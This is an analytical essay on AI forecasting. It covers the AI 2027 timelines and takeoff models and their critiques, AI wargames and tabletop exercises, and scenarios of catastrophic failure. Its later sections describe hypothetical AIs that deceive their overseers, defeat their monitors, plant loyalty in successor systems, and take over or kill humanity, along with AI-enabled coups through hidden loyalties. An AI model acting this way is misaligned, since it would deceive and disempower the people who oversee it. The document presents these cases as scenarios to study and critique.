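For 2027, the limit comes from an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, expressed as a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. In the step from Agent-3 to Agent-4, for example, Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", which matches the best engineer at coding, and the next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human at every part of AI research. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates that human researchers alone would need about four years to get from the coder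 to the researcher, with an 80 percent range of 1.5 to 10 years. It also gives a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.

The supplement gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5 and the superhuman researcher a multiplier of 25. At a constant 5, the four years (48 months) shrink to 9.6 months. At a constant 25, they shrink to about two. The true figure lies in between, because the multiplier rises as the AI improves. If it rises by the same proportion for each unit of progress, the time needed is

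(48 / 5) × (1 − 1/5) / ln 5 ≈ 4.8 months.

Counting from March 2027, that leads to August, which is the date in the story.

This left the writers little time for politics. They had to fit the leak, the public backlash, the congressional subpoenas and the committee's decision between the superhuman researcher in August and superintelligence in December. A treaty with China would have been hard to negotiate in those months. Kokotajlo and colleagues think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, getting from the superhuman researcher to superintelligence would take two years, and the United States would elect a new president during that time.

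*Review: AI 2027*, from Inference Magazine, disputes the multiplier of 5. It argues that AI companies are short of chips for experiments, so more programmers would not help much. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder and, by the review's count, has 5 million chips for experiments, or 25 per copy. The reviewer expects a superhuman coder to make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast. If the multiplier stayed at 3, the same 48 months of work would take 16 months, and at 1.2 it would take 40. The supplement had already allowed for a chip shortage, which is why its multiplier is modest for such a large workforce. Whether the events of 2027 take one year or several depends on how severe the shortage is.

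The story also differs from its supplement in places. Agent-3 speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4 in the story and 5 in the supplement. According to the review, the supplement puts superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than the story does.

### Why 2027?

When Lifland and Kokotajlo started writing the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He thought AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks, and that a few more orders of magnitude of training on long tasks might be enough. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and the team's medians ranged from 2028 to 2035. Changing the year would have meant a lot of rewriting. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a team member as saying that it was too late to move everything back a year, so they published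 it anyway.

The team could still defend 2027 as the most likely single year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement on dates, gives Lifland's median for a superhuman coder as 2030, with an 80 percent range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Half of his probability therefore fell within about five years, with the other half spread over several decades. By the team's medians, a reader who planned for AGI in 2027 was more likely than not to be too early.

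The original page explained this in its first footnote, but many readers missed the footnote or were not satisfied by it. Lifland told AXRP that people focused on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn it was not the median. He partly blamed the name. In November 2025 the team moved the explanation into the introduction. The misunderstanding was predictable, because a year in a title looks like a forecast for that year, and few people read footnotes. But Lifland also thought many readers had rightly concluded that AGI could come soon.

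### The dispute over the timelines model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the supplement on dates. The simpler of the supplement's two models extends the evaluation group METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best public system had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent success. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic estimated that a system would need a horizon of a month and a half to count as a superhuman coder, while Lifland estimated ten years.

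They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to a constant doubling time, 10 percent to a slowdown, and 45 percent to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. However many there are, they never add up to more than

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

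The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, and would do so on the same day even if it had started at one second instead of 15 minutes. titotal objected that this was a strange curve to rely on, since neither theory nor data gave much reason to prefer it.

The table shows how much depends on the choice. It is based on 2,000 working hours a year and leaves out the model's other adjustments, including any help AI gives to research.

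| Shape of the curve | Horizon needed: 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Horizon needed: 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | late 2028 | spring 2031 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | summer 2027 | spring 2028 |

With Lifland's threshold, the curve's shape alone moves the date by three years. titotal also showed that many curves fit the few existing measurements but predict very different futures, and that the model fitted the past badly when run backwards. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another writer, repeats titotal's finding that the curve the team had shown the public did not match the one in its simulations. Kokotajlo and colleagues later replaced the public graph.

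The team answered briefly at the time and at length in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It conceded several errors, the most important being a bug in the code that estimates how much AI speeds up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, the multiplier halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing this made the median about nine months later. This fix, corrections from another critic named Peter Johnson, and a few of the team's own corrections together moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30 percent. The team paid both critics $500 and called such revisions normal in a young field. It still rejected the word "bad", arguing that a 30 percent chance is reason enough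 to take 2027 seriously. But the model was not ready to support a date, since its median moved by more than two years after outsiders checked it.

The team defended the superexponential curve and said it should have given the curve more than 45 percent. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. Its second argument is that the skills needed for long tasks, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over from one long task to another. For example, someone who can manage a thousand-year project would need to learn little more to manage a two-thousand-year one.

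These are good reasons to expect the curve to bend at some point, but they don't show that it has begun to bend or that 10 percent is the right figure. Lifland, who by the time of the AXRP interview thought superexponential growth was about 90 percent likely, called the difficulty of setting its shape one of the method's two biggest limitations. He had set it mostly by judging how much harder some tasks are than others, and gave a little weight to the past data. He also expected success rates to eventually fall less steeply as tasks got longer, but said this did not seem to be happening yet.

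The two sides also disagreed about how such a model should be used. titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model that lacks strong theoretical support or a good match with data, and should choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The team replied that nobody can avoid guessing. Law school, for example, costs a lot now and pays off over decades, so someone who ignores AGI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming it is far away. The team argued that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone.

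That is a fair defence of building the model, but readers also need to know how much the result depends on intuition. The original supplement, with its simulations and probability curves, did not make this clear enough. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment."

### What survives if the model fails?

Little of the story came from the timelines model, so most of it stands even if that model is wrong. Lifland told AXRP how the team used each supplement. The team finished much of the work on computing power early and put the figures straight into the story. For the AI's goals, it listed several hypotheses and used the one it thought most likely. The takeoff forecast influenced how far apart the milestones were. The timelines model came late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, and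 it mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

titotal's critique therefore does not refute the story. But the model also supports the story less than its place beside the text suggests. A reader who took 2027 seriously because a simulation had produced it should now take it less seriously. What remains is the judgement of several people who have thought about the subject for years, which is worth something, but is a different kind of evidence.

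If the date is wrong, changing only the years may not be enough. Lifland expects that the later AI automates coding, the slower progress will probably be afterwards. If coding is automated early, that must have taken relatively little computing power and research, and the steps after it will probably take little too. By the time of the interview, his median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with a 20 percent chance of more than about ten. A version of *AI 2027* set in the 2030s should probably give the Oversight Committee more than a few weeks to decide.

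The expectation that AI will automate AI research does not depend on the disputed curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superexponential growth and still predicts almost complete automation in about 2032. It does not predict how fast AI would improve after that, so it does not support the rapid takeoff in the story. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates to the supplement, predicted a superhuman coder in 2033. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives some of FutureSearch's reasons: governments may intervene, and leading companies may suffer setbacks or may not make such a system their first priority.

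Events since then have supported the story's date more than the corrected model did. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*. This doesn't repair the model, which could have reached a nearly correct result through faulty reasoning.

### A history in 75 minutes

The AI Futures Project hoped that people who disagreed would write their own scenarios. titotal wrote one, though not as a forecast. Lifland said the alternatives were less exciting than the team had hoped. Few people can spend a year on a scenario, but workshop participants can each write a rough one in an afternoon.

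The template *[Your name]’s AGI scenario* gives each participant 75 minutes and recommends that organisers allow more if they can. Participants spend the first 35 minutes on the run-up to the first AGI, defined as a system as skilled as the best humans at every cognitive task, while being faster and cheaper. They write down when AGI arrives, who builds it, how far behind the others are, whether anyone steals it and what goals it has. In the remaining 40 minutes, they describe whether AI automates AI research, whether superintelligence follows, what governments do and how the story ends. Participants are asked to give their best guess, as specifically as possible, rather than try to entertain or prove a point.

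Participants follow the same order as *AI 2027* and answer many of the same questions. But they have no time to calculate how many chips a company could own, or to redraft a history that turns out not to make sense. They also have only thirty-five minutes to cover all the years before AGI, which leaves little room for slow processes such as building power stations or passing laws. As predictions, their histories deserve much less weight than one that a team has redrafted and a hundred people have read.

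Workshop scenarios have the advantage that many people write them separately. *AI 2027* is a single text whose writers had to settle their disagreements to produce it, and a reader sees only the result. In a workshop, one participant may have China steal the first AGI while another has the theft fail, and each can ask the other why. The template gives this as a reason for writing scenarios, because specific stories bring out interesting disagreements.

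## What do role-playing exercises add?

Someone who writes a scenario alone decides what every company and government does. If China steals a model in the story, the same person chooses the theft, the American response and China's answer to that response. In a tabletop exercise, different people make these decisions. Each plays a company, a government or an AI system with its own goals, and a facilitator rules on what happens when their moves conflict. The scenario is the record of those moves and rulings.

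In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) place tabletop exercises between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players say what they would do and why, but their choices usually don't affect the story. A full-scale wargame is the best at modelling complicated interactions, but it can last more than a week and take a year to plan. The researchers' own tabletop exercise, Intelligence Rising, takes about four and a half hours.

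### One turn of Intelligence Rising

The game usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing states and two representing technology companies. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. A "technology tree" shows which advances in AI depend on which others. Radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. In the game, it can be either a goal-driven AGI agent or a broad collection of AI services.

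Each turn covers two years. The following hypothetical turn combines moves that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe. The teams first negotiate. The American government asks Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons, and Alphabet wants favourable regulation in return. Every team then commits to at most two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and divides its research effort among projects. The American government offers more visas to AI researchers. Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, and Tencent pays for university scholarships. The Chinese government secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research.

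No team knows what the others have chosen until the facilitator resolves all the actions together. The facilitator decides whether the theft succeeds by considering both sides' cyber power and rolling a die. If it succeeds, the facilitator tells the Chinese players privately, and Alphabet starts the next turn thinking it is still ahead. New AI products also cause problems such as unemployment or disinformation. If nobody deals with them, global stability falls, typically from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Any team that deploys radically transformative AI must make a final roll to find out whether its system is safe.

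### What recurred in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. They asked what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the games had changed the facilitators' views. Three facilitators wrote their answers separately, then grouped the answers in a session led by a fourth author.

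Their answers to the second question fell into twelve patterns. Companies raced one another and lectured governments about safety while often neglecting it themselves. All the players hoarded researchers, chips and data, and most games involved hacking. American and Chinese companies sided with their own governments. The American government and its companies argued over autonomous weapons but usually reached a deal. Government policy came late, and American elections disrupted it further. Conflict over Taiwan was common but rarely decisive, and interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it.

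Late in the games, several teams often reached radically transformative AI at once, or the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from deploying it. Cooperation usually required governments to take over companies or form partnerships with them. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one party usually cheated.

A lone writer can easily overlook the attack by the losing side. A writer who sees safety as a technical problem may end the story when a careful developer builds a safe system. In the games, careful safety work often made no difference because a rival state feared permanent domination and started a conflict first. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome depends on an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments.

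No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Ignorance of the risks is a poor explanation, since many of the players already worked on AI risk or were training to. But the game may discourage delay more than reality does, because a team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance to win, while a real company that waited would still be in business the next day.

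### How much came from the rules?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Companies outpaced governments in most of the games they observed, partly because of this design. The rules also reward states for accumulating power, so it's not surprising that states did so. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each one whether it will comply, which prompts every team to consider cheating.

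The safety roll has a similar effect. Each team that deploys radically transformative AI rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. If every team has an 80 percent chance of a safe system, the chance that all the systems are safe is 80 percent with one team, 64 percent with two, and about 51 percent with three. Races therefore end badly more often even if the players are no more reckless. That may well be true of the real world too, but the game can't provide evidence for it because it is built into the rules.

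Players' behaviour is more informative when no rule called for it. Players for China and Tencent tended to sit at the same table and plan together, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. Even this may reflect how the players imagined China more than it reflects China itself. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China, and 8 were fully remote. All five conference games were at effective altruism events, where many people worry about AI risk.

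This matters for one of the study's more surprising results, that the facilitators grew more willing to accept China winning the race, especially under an agreement that preserved Western autonomy. One reason was that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. But their portrayal is weak evidence about the Chinese government, because these players were mostly from Europe and the United States, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that a confident portrayal may not be accurate.

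The paper also reports other limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the data and wrote the paper. They were similar in age, gender and academic background, and shared lessons as they went, so their recollections were not independent. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The game also gave the main parts to large firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, although smaller companies were producing much of the most innovative AI.

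### Do players reach an equilibrium?

The exercise that informed *AI 2027* starts much later in the story. In the version that AI Futures Project offers to other groups, 8 to 14 people play for four hours. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. AI Futures Project chose this moment because it is the last one in its scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, the organization expects major governments to consider extreme moves.

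The group has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players who included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some runs and is misaligned in others. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war. Every run also starts with a stolen model and two countries racing, so the cyberattacks are less informative than the variety of endings.

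The AI Futures Project argues in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that the exercise produces scenarios "roughly in equilibrium" because each participant follows the incentives and goals of a role. In an equilibrium, no actor could do better by changing only its own actions. This is a useful standard for both scenarios and policy proposals. A lone writer may forget that a country will look for ways out of a treaty it has signed, but the person playing that country probably won't.

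However, players can follow their incentives and still not reach an equilibrium. In Intelligence Rising, players often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their research and that years of work might have been for nothing. If they had known, many would presumably have used an earlier action to improve security. Their stories were therefore out of equilibrium even though everyone was trying to win. To get closer, the same people would have to replay the game, adjusting to one another each time, until nobody wanted to change a move. But real governments will get only one attempt, so a story full of damaging surprises may be more realistic than an equilibrium.

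Real leaders may not follow their incentives either. One reader of the group's essay pointed to Donald Trump's tariffs and inconsistent export controls, and argued that a personal insult from Xi Jinping could shift American policy even if neither country's interests had changed. The group accepts that actors sometimes behave against their interests, but wants scenarios to explain why. In a game, whoever writes the roles also sets the players' incentives. A player told to maximise national power will behave differently from one told to win re-election.

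A game can still show how a plan fares when other people have different priorities. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to test their strategies against rapid AI progress and geopolitical stress. According to *AGI × Animals Wargame*, the moves of the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. Mass mobilisation, a standard campaigning method, struggled against political crackdowns. The organisers had chosen players with influence in the movement, so the strategy's failure was seen by people who might have to change it.

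### Crises for officials

RAND's exercises put all the players on the same side. They follow a method called "The Day After". RAND used it to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to information warfare, in an exercise run six times in 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. A current version takes two hours and needs no preparation. Players act as senior members of the US National Security Council, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

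*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four such runs. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second, a week later, investigators have traced it to AI agents spreading around the world outside anyone's control. The players recommend a response in each turn. They then look back at their first decisions, and in some runs discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

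The players' main difficulty was that the best responses ruled each other out. If China was behind the attack, they wanted to mobilise forces to deter a move on Taiwan. If a rogue AI was behind it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They also found that they didn't know which systems the government could shut down, or whether it could shut down any. One run is enough to expose a missing plan like this, however likely or unlikely the crisis is.

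But the second turn is written in advance, so the players' decisions in the first don't change it. This makes the exercise closer to a decision game than to a tabletop exercise in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' classification. It can show what officials would want to know, but not how an opponent would exploit their choices. The mix of players also matters. Smith and colleagues' attendance figures add up to 50 people, of whom 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere and only 17 were current or former government officials.

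Players' existing beliefs can also decide the result. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) did six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. The exercise revealed this disagreement but could not settle it.

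Other exercises have exposed more practical gaps. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on ten runs, with 119 participants, of an exercise about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France in the role of cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks, and the government had funded its developer. Acting against the company therefore meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis, so they wanted thresholds for deciding this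 agreed in advance.

### The Canadian workshop

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office did without roles altogether. On 26 March 2025, they brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to Ottawa to discuss scenarios that the organisers had prepared. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain that these came from five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They chose five, favouring extreme futures that governments tend to neglect:

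- AI Stall: capabilities barely improve by 2030, but adoption spreads.
- Precarious Precipice: AI is very capable and mostly controllable, and AGI may be one breakthrough away.
- Hypercompetition: two or more companies or states control superintelligences.
- Hyperpower: a single company or state controls the only superintelligence.
- Rogue ASI: nobody can control the superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought it very unlikely that people could control a superintelligence by 2030. Because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control, they included two scenarios in which people achieve it.

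They mainly recommend that governments start preparing now for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. They also call for limits on AI in key military decisions, arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and checks to stop any one person, faction or country from taking control of the most powerful systems. They argue that nobody should develop AGI or superintelligence until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process. They distinguish "no regrets" measures, which are useful in most futures, from "necessary bets", which address a particular one, but advise governments to begin both as soon as possible.

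Discussion without role-play identified one of the dangers that also came up in Intelligence Rising. The group that imagined an American monopoly on superintelligence feared that a rival would strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The group that imagined a Chinese monopoly found no benefits in it, and some members called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". In a role-playing exercise, someone playing the Chinese government would at least have had to explain that government's goals.

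### Why the endings can't be counted

Repeated games can show how volunteers tend to act under particular rules and facilitators, but not how the boards of real companies would act. If 43 independent teams all refused to delay deployment, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 7 percent of such teams would delay, because 0.93⁴³ is a little under 0.05. More games of the same kind would make this estimate more precise, but it would still apply only to volunteers playing under the same conditions.

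Researchers can design games to measure behaviour. War on the Rocks describes Tantalus, a deterrence game in which players choose an action and then receive threats from the others. Its designers use games as experiments that produce large datasets. With fixed rules and many players, they can compare how people respond to different threats. The data only cover choices within a game, so researchers still have to show that governments would choose the same way.

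RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations, but RAND's Rich Girven describes their goal as preparedness, not prediction. News coverage can obscure that distinction. In October 2026, Wilkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI companies were rehearsing for a political backlash against their products. Lawson (2026) objected in *The Day After 2* that the media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat. An exercise that begins with a catastrophe can show who is unprepared for it, but it is not evidence that the catastrophe is likely, because the organisers assumed it from the start.

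## Which failures do the scenarios describe?

Unlike an exercise, a failure scenario needs an account of how the catastrophe came about. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, supposes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have led there. He groups the possible causes into five families: people misuse AI, misaligned AI escapes human control, a few people seize power, authoritarian countries gain the upper hand over democracies, or many smaller problems combine into what he calls a "hot mess". He thinks a good outcome is more likely than any of this.

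The remedies for different causes conflict, so it matters which cause one is worried about. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder, but also gives them more power over everyone else.

"Very badly" can also mean several things. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but can never regain influence over the future. They insist that each step towards such an outcome needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a disaster does not show that it would spread worldwide or that the survivors could not recover.

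### Takeover by misaligned AI

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the failure begins when the company OpenBrain trains its AI, Agent-4. OpenBrain mostly rewards Agent-4 for completing difficult tasks. The company also tries to reward honesty, but it can check only a narrow range of answers, so elsewhere a convincing falsehood scores as well as the truth. Agent-4 ends up with whatever goals earned the highest scores, rather than the goals OpenBrain wrote down. *AI 2027* compares it to a chief executive who wants profit and treats regulations as an annoyance.

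The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4's goals unchanged. In November 2027, Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 gives such good advice that the company and the government grant it more and more authority. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Yet nothing has visibly gone wrong by then, and the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier.

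In 2028, Agent-5 reaches the public, and the government supports people who lose their jobs so well that they are happy to leave them. Agent-5 also convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. By the end of the year, new industrial zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everybody but actually serves the two misaligned systems that designed it together. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

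People therefore lose control about two and a half years before they die, and for most of that time their lives improve. The sceptics in the story keep predicting disasters that don't happen and become the butt of jokes.

The persuasion in this story is more plausible than it sounds. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the events would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, since many important people already want to trust it. The industrial growth is harder to accept. The world economy doubles about every twenty years, but the robot economy in the story doubles in less than a year. The writers compare this to a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, but the comparison is incomplete because a car factory does not also produce mines, power stations and more car factories.

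Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a faster story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Barak's retelling, a single AI called Sable acquires the goal of taking over and escapes its developer. It causes a pandemic, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources. It uses these to become more intelligent, and makes the Earth uninhabitable as it pursues its goals. Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability and places its chain of AI systems inside believable companies and government agencies.

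Both stories need an AI that secretly pursues a long-term goal of its own, and Barak doubts that current methods are producing one. When a current model fails at a task, the failure is usually related to the task. The model may exploit a loophole in the instructions, or follow them so eagerly that it breaks a rule any user would have taken for granted. It generally does not pretend to do the task while working on something unrelated. Barak calls this "bounded misalignment". If this pattern continues, developers can use one AI to monitor another, since the two will not conspire. In *AI 2027*, monitoring fails because some of the monitors are too weak to keep up with Agent-5 and the strongest sides with it.

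Barak also observes that models can already plan at length without apparent scheming. An OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry reasoned at such length that a summary ran to 125 pages. This is evidence against the idea that planning ability by itself brings hidden goals. It is weaker evidence about future models, and Barak admits that scheming will become harder to test for as models grow more aware of their situation.

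Barak does not expect misalignment to stay constant once AI systems build their successors. If misalignment were a single quantity that fell by 10 percent with each generation, about a third would remain after ten generations. If it rose by 10 percent each time, it would grow to 2.6 times its original level. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink with effort and investment, but he says this remains to be seen.

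In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, argues that the biological attack at the end of the story is far from certain to succeed because the defenders would have powerful AI too. Kokotajlo answered in a discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that, in the race ending, nobody works out in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the defenders would be relying on the attacker's allies. Buterin's objection therefore succeeds only if somebody has a trustworthy AI of comparable strength, which depends on alignment.

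AI Impacts, a research group, lists a broader doubt, that being more competent may not beat every other form of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly avoid this objection because the people in their story hand over power voluntarily. The race ending is therefore more similar than it first appears to scenarios in which no AI ever plans a takeover.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that AI failure probably won't look like a malicious AI suddenly overpowering humanity. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime. Christiano expects automated law enforcement to reduce complaints in useful ways at first, and eventually by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain. Companies,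 investors and legislators would have similar problems with their own measures of success.

For a while, people notice these failures and choose better measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they need AI to choose the measures too, and they have to judge its work by yet another measure. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree at any one time that something has gone wrong, partly because they do get richer for some time.

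Christiano also describes a more violent possibility, in which training produces AI systems that want influence for its own sake. These systems would do well in training because that is how they gain influence, so their developers might not be able to tell them from systems that simply want to do the job. They would remain useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack created a crisis from which people could not recover, and then many of them would fail or turn on people at once. Even without such a crisis, military leaders might one day find that their automated forces ignore an order. A commenter complained that Christiano's wording led readers to imagine a future without robot armies, although any effective army would be robotic by then.

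The scenario depends on people continuing to delegate to AI after they have seen things go wrong. On the AXRP podcast in 2021, Christiano gave one reason they might be unable to stop. Once people have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, those employees could prevent anyone from reversing the change.

Competition is another reason. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines software that can do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it make faster and better deals, and the rest have to follow. The most automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, and form what Critch calls a "production web" that no longer needs human workers. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so regulators can't show that the companies are doing harm.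 By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times, changing who does what. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more comes from competition, not from any particular company. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one dangerous company would likewise let another take its place.

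However, the ending of Critch's story requires misalignment as well as competition. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, but its shareholders would presumably want to stay alive. Critch's companies are dangerous because training has left them with goals that nobody fully understands. This misalignment can be much cruder than Agent-4's.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because they need people. Wages make up about 60 percent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. A coffee shop tries to sell coffee people like because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers no longer need people to do it. People can still vote and choose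 what to buy, but companies and governments have less reason to respond to those choices.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while their share of the economy shrinks. If human incomes grew by 3 percent a year in an economy growing by 30 percent, people would be about a third richer after ten years, but their share of all income would have fallen to about a tenth of what it was. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities are unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, from displaced workers to people who cannot pay for basic needs.

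*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes people losing control through a long series of delegations, each of which is often sensible. A hospital that lets an AI arrange its rota gives up very little control, but if every institution delegates every decision, people may lose the ability to choose their society's goals.

Barak's best answer is that people can vote. He doubts that a government could ignore widespread economic pain as long as democracy survives, especially when dislike of AI is one of the few things American voters of both parties share. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the economic and political problems make each other worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and a government funded by taxes on AI needs its citizens less.

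Oil states offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares such a government to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn their money from oil and so have little reason to look after their people. It adds that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little political power, which is good evidence that a state can stop needing its people's consent. This supports relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

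### A few people take power

An AI that obeys perfectly would prevent the race ending of *AI 2027*, but it would also be ideal for somebody planning a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this danger in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, a leader no longer has to persuade them.

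Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a hidden loyalty, which would persist when the government and the army began to use them. Or a small group could keep exclusive control of an AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design.

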